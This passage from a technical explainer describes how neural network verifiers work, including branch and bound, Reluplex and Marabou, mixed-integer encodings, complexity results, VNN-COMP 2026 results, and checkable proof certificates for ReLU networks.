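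Relaxing several layers jointly does not help in general unless the relaxation covers the whole network. Mao and colleagues, who formalised their proofs in Lean, conclude that convex relaxation can be part of a complete verifier but cannot be one by itself. Their theorem concerns worst-case networks, so it does not show that the networks people train are this hard to bound.

### Training networks that are easier to bound

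Certified training changes the network rather than the method of computing bounds. For each training image, the program bounds the network's outputs over all permitted changes to the image. It then calculates a worst-case loss from the lower bound on the right class's score and the upper bounds on the other classes' scores, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This favours weights for which the bounds are tight.

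Salman and colleagues' tests included digit classifiers trained this way, using linear bounds. For pixel changes of up to 0.1, the exact solver finished, and 14.45% of test images were vulnerable. The fast method's bound was 18.32%, much closer to the exact figure than for the other networks. But the error on unaltered images was 4.09%, compared with 2.05% for the same design with ordinary training. Training for changes of up to 0.3 raised the error on unaltered images to 39.22%.

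Intervals work better for training than more precise relaxations. Baader and colleagues cite Jovanović and others' explanation that training works well only if the bound changes smoothly with the weights and is not too sensitive to them. Of the methods Jovanović's group studied, only intervals met both conditions. However, training for tight intervals severely restricts the network, which lowers its accuracy.

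Some of this may be unavoidable. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, studied points on a line, spaced 2 apart, with alternating classes. With nine or more points, interval arithmetic cannot prove any network with one hidden layer robust within distance 0.5 of every point, although some networks are that robust. If the proofs must cover everything up to where neighbouring regions meet, three points are enough to make interval arithmetic fail for every ReLU network, whatever its shape. If there are gaps between the regions, the proofs can succeed for deeper networks. An earlier theorem shows that any continuous function can be approximated by a network whose interval bounds are as accurate as one likes, but it does not show that training will find such a network or that the network will be small.

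Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers, including the two mentioned earlier. All six were trained with MTL-IBP, a recent method that combines losses from adversarial examples and interval bounds. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, and TinyImageNet has 200. For each network, the winning verifier had 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images.

| Data set and largest pixel change | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Timed out |
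|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In 2021 Mirman and colleagues reported that the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 95% and the best certified accuracy was 60.5%. The best certified accuracy in the table is less than six points above that 2021 figure.

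The certified figures are lower limits, since some of the images that timed out may also be robust. The table therefore doesn't show whether the wide or the standard network is more robust to changes of 2/255. The wide network's certified figure is almost six points lower, but if every timed-out image were robust, it would score 74.61% and the standard network 72.62%.

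## Settling the question exactly by splitting cases

For the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove that y ≤ 2.5. A verifier can remove the error by splitting each unstable ReLU into two cases, one for each sign of its input, since the ReLU is linear in each case.

Suppose the verifier first splits on the sign of z₁ = x₁ + x₂. If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y = h₂. Since h₂ is at most 2 whatever the sign of z₂, this case is settled.

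If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂. The upper line for h₂ is still (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, and the two add up to 3x₁/2 + x₂/2 + 1, which reaches 3 when both inputs are 1. This case therefore needs a second split, on the sign of z₂ = x₁ − x₂:

- If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
- If z₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

The splits form a tree whose three final cases, or leaves, together cover every input, so the claim is proved. Listing every combination of signs would have taken four cases, only one more, but in a network with 300 ReLUs, a leaf reached after 20 splits can replace up to 2^280 combinations.

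### Branch and bound

Most of today's leading verifiers use this method, called branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original question. It takes a case from the list and bounds the output with a fast method such as DeepPoly or CROWN. If the bound proves the property, the case is closed. If not, the verifier picks a ReLU whose sign is not yet known and adds two cases to the list, one for each sign.

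When the list is empty, the property holds. If every ReLU in a case has a fixed sign, the network is a single linear function there, so if the property still fails, the failure is real. The loop must end because the number of ReLUs is finite. In practice, verifiers also search for counterexamples directly, since finding one makes it unnecessary to check the remaining cases.

The size of the tree depends on how tight the bounds are and which ReLUs the verifier splits. Ren and colleagues recorded the trees that the verifier α,β-CROWN built for five image classifiers. The trees ranged from 163 nodes for one digit classifier to 2,535 for another. The bound almost always improved from one node to the next, so checking every node on a path is often wasteful. Their method fixes several ReLUs at once and backs up if it has gone further than necessary. On 500 questions, it reduced the average running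 time by 17% to 30%.

A verifier can also split the inputs. In the example, cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and then at 0.5 gives three boxes, on which the upper lines give the bounds y ≤ 1.34, y ≤ 1.8 and y ≤ 2.4, again enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. But repeated halving would never prove the sharper claim y ≤ 2, which the three ReLU cases do. Any box that reaches the corner (1, 1) contains points with z₂ on both sides of zero, so the upper line for h₂ stays slightly too high there. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. PyRAT, for instance, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

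### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex, from 2017, is designed to avoid splitting where possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex assigns each variable a value, which may be outside its allowed range, and then repairs the violations one at a time. If a variable is out of range and no other variable can be adjusted to correct it, the system has no solution.

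Reluplex treats the input z and output h of each ReLU as separate variables, which may temporarily disagree. *Reluplex* illustrates this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The question is whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0, and the repairs go as follows:

1. The output is too small, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal h₁ + h₂, so the solver raises h₁ to 0.5.
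3. Now h₁ disagrees with z₁, which is still 0, so the solver raises z₁ to 0.5.
4. Since z₁ = x and z₂ = −x, the solver sets x to 0.5 and z₂ to −0.5.

Everything now agrees, including h₂ = 0, and x = 0.5 answers the question without a single split.

When a property is true, no such assignment exists, and the repairs could repeat endlessly. Reluplex therefore splits on a ReLU after repairing it five times. Each split tightens the limits on other variables, which often fixes the signs of more ReLUs. In the tests on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix the rest. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to the split that caused it, so if it has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the fifth, it undoes the last three at once.

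The search was still slow. Checking one property of the collision-avoidance networks took more than 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days for 41 networks, and four more networks timed out. Marabou, the 2019 successor, kept the basic design but added support for other piecewise-linear functions, tighter bounds from reasoning about whole layers, and a way to divide a problem among many processors.

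### Mixed-integer encoding

A general-purpose optimiser can also do the splitting. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe the usual encoding of a ReLU. It introduces a number s for the part of z that the ReLU removes, and a switch a that must be 0 or 1:

h − s = z, h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, h ≤ M⁺(1 − a), s ≤ M⁻a.

The constants must be large enough that z always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. If a = 0, then s = 0 and h = z. If a = 1, then h = 0 and z cannot be positive. Apart from the switches, everything is linear, so a mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi can search for a counterexample.

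Such a solver usually begins by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. In the two-unit example, M⁺ and M⁻ are both 2, so the last two constraints add up to h + s ≤ 2. Substituting s = h − z gives h ≤ z/2 + 1, which is the upper line of the triangle. The solver therefore starts from the triangle relaxation and improves on it by splitting on the switches. α,β-CROWN uses this encoding for smaller networks. It first computes tight bounds with its own methods, because smaller constants give smaller triangles.

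*Reluplex* compared the two approaches on eight simple questions about the collision-avoidance networks. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

### Split constraints on a graphics processor

α,β-CROWN uses β-CROWN to bound the individual cases. Fixing a ReLU's sign makes the ReLU linear, but it also excludes some inputs, and ordinary bound propagation does not use this information. For example, take the claim y ≥ x₁ in the case where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0. Here y = x₁ + x₂, so the verifier has to show that x₂ ≥ 0. On the full box of inputs, x₂ can be −1. But every input in this case satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0. Subtracting multiples of these two quantities can only make an expression smaller, so for any β₁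 and β₂ that are at least 0,

x₂ ≥ x₂ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₂ − x₁).

When both multipliers are 1/2, the right-hand side is 0, which proves the claim.

β-CROWN attaches a multiplier to every split and improves the multipliers by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does with the slopes of the lower lines. A graphics processor can bound many cases at once this way, without calling a linear programming solver for each.

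A cutting plane is an inequality that holds for every real run of the network but excludes some of the impossible points that the relaxation allows, so adding it can tighten the bounds further. The joint bound h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1 is a cutting plane for the two-unit network. α,β-CROWN can also derive cutting planes from cases it has already closed. Suppose it closes a case with ten fixed ReLUs, but the proof depends only on ReLUs 3 and 7 being active. An active ReLU has its switch at 0, so any counterexample must satisfy a₃ + a₇ ≥ 1. The verifier can use this inequality in every other branch.

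### Conflict learning in NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT records the same kind of information as a logical rule. It adapts conflict-driven clause learning, the standard technique in programs that solve logic puzzles with true-or-false variables. Each ReLU gets one such variable, which is true if the ReLU is active. NeuralSAT then repeats four steps:

1. It guesses the value of one variable.
2. It works out which other values follow from the rules recorded so far.
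3. It uses output bounds and linear programming to check whether a counterexample could still exist.
4. If none can, it identifies the guesses responsible, records a rule against that combination, and returns to the point where the rule first applies.

For example, the rule "ReLUs 3 and 7 are not both active" lets NeuralSAT set ReLU 7 to inactive in any branch where ReLU 3 is active. NeuralSAT has proved the property once the rules leave no combination to try. For the two-unit network, three rules are enough, one for each leaf of the tree.

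### Why no method is fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear specification is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short justification that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

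The usual proof that this is hard turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not r" becomes 1 − r, and the whole clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)).

The value of each clause is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of all m clause values, so it can reach m exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

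However, a network's inputs are real numbers. If every variable is 1/2, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause gets the value 1 and every formula appears to be satisfiable. The network therefore needs an additional check that its inputs are 0 or 1. The check in *Reluplex* was faulty: it gives 0 when the input is 1/2, and 0 was a permitted result. Sälzer and Lange repaired this part of the proof. A check that works is to require

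ReLU(x − 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 − x) = 1/2,

which is true only for 0 and 1 if x lies between them.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the argument that the problem is in NP. *Reluplex* had proposed the counterexample as the certificate, without showing that its numbers can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange used the list of ReLU signs instead. Once all the signs are fixed, only a linear program remains, which can be solved in polynomial time. The whole problem therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded in advance, however many inputs there are.

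Deciding whether a property holds for all inputs is co-NP-complete, according to *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024). So some true properties have no short proof in any format, unless NP and co-NP are equal, which most experts believe they are not.

The problem remains hard for simple architectures. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is NP-complete even with one hidden layer and one output. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that it is also NP-complete for deep networks with four units per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. Their proof encodes a list of true-or-false values in that input as base-4 digits, using only 1 and 3. The gap between the two digits matters because the network is a continuous function, so its output cannot jump from one answer to another. The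 problem is easy for networks with one unit per layer, but its difficulty with two or three is still an open question.

These theorems concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no verifier will be fast on every network, and someone could deliberately build a network that is hard to verify. But the theorems do not show that trained networks are hard to verify, or even that most encoded puzzles are. The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks with one hidden layer. Half of the formulas are satisfiable. In this year's verification competition, four tools solved all 100. NNV solved all 50 satisfiable formulas but none of the others, which would have required it to rule out every assignment.

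The difficulty also depends on how a function is written as a network. The competition's ReLUSplitter benchmark takes existing networks and makes stable ReLUs unstable without changing what the networks compute. The properties being checked stay true or false as before, but become harder to prove.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 is the best available comparison of these methods. Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. Ten used a machine with one 24 GB A10G graphics processor. Benchmark authors set the time limits, which were 20 seconds per question for sentence classification and just under two minutes for collision avoidance. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scored 100 and the others scored proportionally. The regular track had 24 benchmarks, so the maximum total score was 2,400.

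*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 regular benchmarks, so the maximum score that year was 1,600. The 2025 figures below come from the scoring that allowed no numerical tolerance in counterexamples.

| Tool | Score 2026 | Proved 2026 | Counterexamples 2026 | Solved 2026 | Score 2025 | Solved 2025 |
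|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1566.9 | 2,575 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | not entered | not entered |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 1228.4 | 2,092 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 1430.2 | 2,437 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 questions in the regular track. Vibecheck, a new tool written largely by an AI coding assistant, came close behind. NeuralSAT solved nearly as many questions as PyRAT but lost points for wrong answers.

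The set of benchmarks has changed and grown since 2025, so the rise in solved questions does not measure progress. The totals also give a lot of weight to one benchmark, sentence classification, which supplied 1,080 of the 3,373 questions and more than half of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples, all for networks with about 4,000 parameters.

In 2017 Reluplex needed hours or days to check many properties of the collision-avoidance networks, and it timed out on several. This year three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds. Some of the speedup comes from faster hardware.

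### What verifiers can solve, and at what cost

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. These properties allowed small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. On vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, it proved only 123 of 200 properties, although each pixel could change by only one grey level. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200, and no other tool produced a counterexample.

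The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs, or other nonlinear steps, remain unsettled over the set of inputs. The choice of questions matters too, since the transformer benchmark excludes those that a simple bounding method could answer. The flight-controller network has only 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. They solved all 80 questions.

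Some proofs cover an entire operating range, but mostly for networks with few inputs. The Cersyve benchmark tests whether safety conditions hold throughout the bounded state space of a control task. Its networks have two to six inputs and between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and three tools solved all 12 problems. For image networks, the input sets cover a much smaller share of the possible inputs. Even for these smaller sets, no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties of the traffic-sign classifiers, whose weights are restricted to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them and left the other nine undecided.

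The clearest figures for how long complete verification takes come from the six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 robustness questions about them (5%), and on 14.33% of the questions about the worst classifier. At 1,000 seconds each, the timeouts alone took about 35 days.

The competition used 60 of these questions, chosen to include many difficult ones. α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties and found 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple, which never splits cases, also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, though it ran without a graphics processor. Case splitting can settle questions that bounds alone cannot, but more computing power may not help much with the remaining 22. Each level of splitting can double the number of cases, so in the worst case a machine a thousand times faster would get only about ten levels deeper.

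## Proof certificates that a small program can check

When a verifier has closed every case, it normally reports a single word, "proved". To rely on it, a user has to trust the code that computed the bounds, the code that split the cases, and the arithmetic of the graphics processor. George Necula's proof-carrying code, published in 1997, removes most of the corresponding trust for ordinary software. A typical use is an operating system that lets users install small filters for selecting network packets. A filter runs inside the core of the system, where a faulty one could overwrite other programs' memory. The exchange has four steps:

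1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. For example, a filter may read the packet but may write only to its own scratch memory.
2. The producer writes a filter, constructs a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both.
3. The receiver's software computes a logical formula from the filter's code. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula. The filter can then run without any further safety checks.

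The receiver computes the formula from the code that arrived. If someone alters the filter on the way, the formula changes too, and the old proof either fails or happens to show that the altered filter is also safe. The receiver must trust the policy, the program that computes the formula, and the checker with its logical rules, but not the producer, the compiler or the tool that found the proof.

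The proof is harder to produce for a neural network. Memory safety means much the same thing for every program, and a compiler can often supply the proof because it has the information needed to show that each memory access is in range. A network's code is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons, so its memory safety is easy to prove and not very informative. The receiver cares about a property of the weights, such as φ₃ for the collision-avoidance networks. Nobody knows in advance why the weights have that property, so a verifier has to search for the proof. The proof's length depends on how many cases the search needed, and the producer has to search again after retraining.

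### Wrong verdicts in the competition

Verifiers make mistakes. For the regular track of this year's competition, Ladner and colleagues counted the results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2, while CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each.

The table's counts include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug made the tool's counterexamples invalid, which probably accounts for much of its total. But false proofs could be more common than the table shows, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and can penalise a "proved" result only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

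A short list of known errors is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox, for example, samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if the extremes it found satisfy the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 204 of them, yet the table lists only two errors of any kind for this tool.

ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer properties, far more than the winner, but this result is harder to interpret. The benchmark's designers had removed the properties for which their own attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method for transformers or a bug, and we can't tell which from the competition's results.

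One way to check verifiers is to test them on questions with known answers. SoundnessBench, for instance, contains counterexamples that its designers planted where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. The benchmark is useful, but it has only 60 questions about two networks, and a verifier can answer them all correctly and still be wrong elsewhere.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer solving and a branch-and-bound routine for graphics processors that its developers call "maybe new". Vibecheck does not appear in the table of errors, so on this record it was at least as reliable as the winner. But coding assistants can now produce a competitive verifier faster than people can review one,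 which makes the question of trust more pressing. If the verifier also had to output a proof, it would matter much less who or what wrote it.

### A contradiction from a list of multipliers

For a verifier that splits cases, the natural certificate is the search tree with a short proof attached to each leaf. The certificate for the two-unit network is small enough to write out. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the verifier assumes y ≥ 2.5 and looks for a contradiction in every leaf.

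In the leaf where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ are both at least 0, the facts y = 2x₁ and x₁ ≤ 1 contradict y ≥ 2.5. To turn this into something a program can check, write the three facts as

y − 2x₁ = 0, x₁ ≤ 1, −y ≤ −2.5,

multiply them by 1, 2 and 1, and add them up. On the left everything cancels, and on the right 0 + 2 − 2.5 leaves −0.5. The sum is 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so no input in this leaf satisfies all three facts. The multipliers 1, 2 and 1 are the certificate.

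Such a list is called a Farkas certificate, after Gyula Farkas's lemma. The lemma implies that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when multiplying them by some nonnegative multipliers and adding the results gives an impossible statement of this kind. A certificate therefore exists for every leaf whose linear constraints contradict each other. Finding the multipliers requires solving a linear program, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

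The checker can be very short. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, writes the constraints as Av ≤ b, where v lists all the variables and each equation is written as two inequalities, one in each direction. The certificate is a list of fractions λ. The checker accepts λ if and only if no entry is negative, λᵀA is exactly zero, and λᵀb is negative.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, uses a slightly different format, which Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*. They knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could produce proofs of this kind. Marabou keeps the equations separate from the upper and lower bounds on the variables, and it stores multipliers only for the equations. In the same leaf, the equations are

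h₁ + h₂ − y = 0,

z₁ − h₁ = 0 and z₂ − h₂ = 0,

x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0.

With every multiplier equal to 1, the equations add up to 2x₁ − y = 0. The checker then computes the largest value of 2x₁ − y within the bounds, which is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the expression can never be 0.

This format tolerates some rounding. Suppose the verifier's arithmetic produced 0.99 instead of 1 as the multiplier of the first equation. The terms in h₁ and h₂ no longer cancel, and the sum becomes 2x₁ − 0.01h₁ − 0.01h₂ − 0.99y. Since h₁ and h₂ are never negative, the sum is still at most 2 − 2.475 = −0.475, and the certificate remains valid. Gokavarapu's routine would reject a list that left 0.01h₁ uncancelled, unless the producer added the inequality h₁ ≥ 0 to absorb the remainder. Neither format works when the rounding error exceeds the margin by which the property holds.

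### Covering every case

Each leaf's certificate concerns only the inputs in that leaf, so the checker must also confirm that the leaves together cover every input. In Isac and colleagues' method, the checker does this one split at a time. It first compares the constraints at the root with the original question. At each split, it looks for a ReLU in the question, with input z and output h, and requires two branches that match its two cases. One branch must add z ≤ 0 and h = 0, and the other must add z ≥ 0 and h = z.

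Each split has one branch for z ≤ 0 and one for z ≥ 0, so any run of the network that satisfies the constraints at the split also satisfies those of at least one branch (both if z = 0). Following the run down the tree therefore leads to a leaf, where the certificate rules it out.

The checker would reject the proof if the leaf where z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 were missing from the example's tree, because the split on z₂ would have only one branch. It would also reject the proof if that leaf's condition z₂ ≤ 0 were changed to z₂ ≤ −1, even if the certificate in every leaf were correct, because inputs such as (0.2, 0.5), for which z₂ is −0.3, would belong to no leaf.

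The leaf where z₁ ≤ 0 also needs the bound h₂ ≤ 2. There h₁ = 0, but the verifier never split on z₂, so no equation connects h₂ to z₂, and the bound has to come from the shape of the ReLU. Marabou records this step as a lemma with two parts. The first is a list of multipliers that proves z₂ ≤ 2 from z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and the input bounds. The second is the name of a rule, here that a nonnegative upper bound on a ReLU's input is also an upper bound on its output. The checker confirms the multipliers, looks up the rule in a fixed list, and adds h₂ ≤ 2 to the proven bounds. Then y = h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, so the leaf is contradictory.

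The fixed list of rules belongs to the trusted base. If it contained a false rule, the checker would accept false lemmas.

### Recording the proof during the search

The multipliers are a by-product of the simplex method. Simplex adds multiples of equations to one another, so every equation it produces is a combination of the original ones. Isac and colleagues changed Marabou to record these combinations. When an equation cannot be satisfied within the bounds, its list of multipliers is the certificate.

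Derived bounds are harder to handle because a single run can tighten bounds many thousands of times. Most of the new bounds play no part in the final contradiction, so storing a proof of each would waste memory. Marabou instead keeps two lists for each variable, one justifying its current lower bound and the other its current upper bound. Whenever a bound improves, Marabou rewrites its list to refer only to the bounds in the original question and those added by splits. The memory needed is proportional to the number of variables times the number of equations, however many bounds the run derives.

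Isac and colleagues tested the method on four properties of each of the 45 collision-avoidance networks, which gave 180 questions. Marabou reported "proved" for 113 of them. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves, about 13,000 per proof, and the checker rejected 77 leaves. The rejected leaves came from 16 proofs, so the other 97 (86%) passed in full.

A property can still be true when the checker rejects a leaf of its proof. The team passed the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver with more precise arithmetic that is far too slow to verify whole networks. It took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that all of them were contradictory. Marabou had therefore reached the right verdicts but produced faulty certificates, probably because of rounding. This suggests using a fast, imprecise verifier for most of the proof and a slow, precise solver to repair the few leaves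 that fail.

Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than answering the questions. The 5.7% figure may be somewhat low, because the team had not yet adapted all of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds and switched off the unadapted ones for the experiment. A user who wanted certificates would also lose whatever speed those methods provide. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general problem in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, since verifiers have to disable any optimisation that the proof format does not support.

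### A checker with a proof of its own

The 2022 checker was a C++ program that used rounded arithmetic, so a bug or a rounding error could let a false certificate through. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, began to rewrite it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Imandra calculates with exact numbers of any length. Its users can also prove theorems about the program they run, rather than about a separate mathematical model that might not match it.

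This first version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker, though it finished each of the collision-avoidance examples in under 40 minutes. The team had proved some facts about the program's linear algebra but had not proved the whole program correct. Storing vectors as search trees made the program faster, but the team proved its theorems about the version that used plain lists, which are easier to reason about.

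The full proof followed two years later in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025), which shows that whenever the checker accepts a tree, the constraints at its root have no solution. For the leaves, the proof needs only the easy half of Farkas' lemma. If a combination of the equations is negative at every point within the bounds, no such point can make all the equations true, because the combination would then be 0. Only the verifier depends on the harder half, which guarantees that suitable multipliers exist.

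On two benchmarks, the verified checker took between 4.56 and 4.76 times as long, on average, as the original verification and checking. Proof-carrying code is most attractive when checking is much faster than proving, but here the most trustworthy checker is slower than the verifier whose work it checks. This may not matter for a collision-avoidance system, because each version of the network needs checking only once, but it would matter for large image classifiers, where the search alone can take many minutes per image.

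The trusted base still contains Imandra's prover, the compiler that turns the checker into machine code, and the software that reads in the verification query. But many other projects use and test the prover and the compiler, whereas few people read the source code of a neural network verifier.

### Making the proofs smaller

Checking time depends on the size of the proof, and proofs can get very large. They also take up memory during the search. Much of their size comes from lemmas that the verifier recorded in case it needed them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents algorithms for shrinking proofs, the best of which made them 37% to 82% smaller on average and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%.

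Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller network, one with fewer units whose output is always at least as large as the original's. If the smaller network's output never exceeds 2.5, the original's doesn't either. The certificate then has two parts, one proving the property for the smaller network and one proving that the smaller network over-approximates the original. An existing verifier such as Marabou can supply the first part, so the new work is in the second. They describe it as work in progress.

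Gokavarapu proves that if a leaf's constraints involve d variables and contradict each other, some certificate for that leaf uses at most d + 1 of the constraints. The leaf worked out above has seven variables (x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂, h₁, h₂ and y), so eight constraints are enough, and its certificate uses seven: the five equations, x₁ ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2.5. This limit is less helpful for a network with thousands of hidden units, and it does not restrict the number of leaves. Some true properties probably have no short proof in any format, in which case no compression method can keep every certificate small.

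The competition's leading tools do not use the simplex method for most of their work, but they could produce similar certificates. A bound from CROWN is a weighted sum of inequalities, as when the two upper lines added up to y ≤ x₁ + 2, and β-CROWN's multipliers for the splits are also weights in such a sum. Gokavarapu argues that verifiers already calculate these numbers and need only export them as exact fractions. His format covers derived bounds as well as contradictions. To certify a bound cᵀv ≤ τ, the multipliers must combine the known inequalities into one whose left side is exactly cᵀv and whose right side is at most τ. He offers definitions, theorems and worked examples but lists no measurements among the paper's contributions, so it is unclear how well this would work on a tree with millions of leaves.

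Some of the pressure to find out may come from the competition. Its rules currently require evidence only when a tool reports a violation, but Ladner and colleagues write that a longer-term goal is to require a proof with every "proved" result too. They point to growing research on the subject, including *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* by NeuralSAT's developers and Matthew Dwyer.

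### Proving the verifier correct instead

Another way to justify trust is to prove that the verifier never gives a wrong answer. Users would then not need certificates, so nobody would have to store or check trees with thousands of leaves. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) does this for a fairly simple kind of program. The program takes a network's outputs for one input and a limit on how fast those outputs can change, and decides whether a small change to the input could alter the class. Its developers wrote it in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what their code should do and a tool checks the proof that it does so. The Lean framework of George and colleagues also allows proofs about methods that compute bounds.

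Desmartin and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a mature verifier such as Marabou, a large library that runs on several platforms. The leading tools also change every year, and each new splitting rule or GPU routine would need a new proof before anyone could use it. With certificates, developers can change the search however they like, as long as it still produces trees that the checker accepts.

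However, certificates can fail after all the work is done. In the 2022 experiment, 16 of the 113 proofs needed repairs. A verified verifier may also run out of time or return "unknown", but when it returns "proved", the result needs no further checking. The direct approach therefore suits short methods that change rarely, while certificates suit large verifiers under constant development, such as Vibecheck.

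### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate can be valid and still prove nothing of interest. For example, if a specification's bounds are mistyped so that the distance ρ must be at least 1800 and at most 1500, every network satisfies it because no value of ρ meets both bounds. Adding −ρ ≤ −1800 and ρ ≤ 1500 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −300, which is a correct Farkas certificate, so the checker is right to accept it.

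This mistake is visible in the certificate because all the multipliers for the network's equations are zero, which means the proof never uses the weights. A receiver could have software look for that. This check would not catch a speed limit in the wrong units or a rule that omits a dangerous situation, so someone who understands the application still has to read the specification, as with the safety policy in Necula's scheme.

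The proof may also concern the wrong network. A supplier might verify one file and then retrain the network, compress its weights or convert it to another format before delivery. The certificate would still be valid, but only for the old file. As in Necula's solution, the receiver's own software should read the file that will run and build the equations from it. Marabou's 2022 certificates did not fully allow this, because the tool simplifies the question before it starts recording the proof, and a bug in that step would not show up in the proof. Even with a complete record, the program that turns a network file into equations must still be trusted. Proving that program correct is difficult as long as the ONNX format has no precise mathematical meaning.

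Finally, the certificate does not account for rounding in the deployed network. This hardly matters for the two-unit network, since the true maximum is 2 and the claimed bound is 2.5. But if a property holds by a margin of only one part in ten million, the deployed network can violate it even though the certificate is correct.

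## The gap between the proved function and the program that runs

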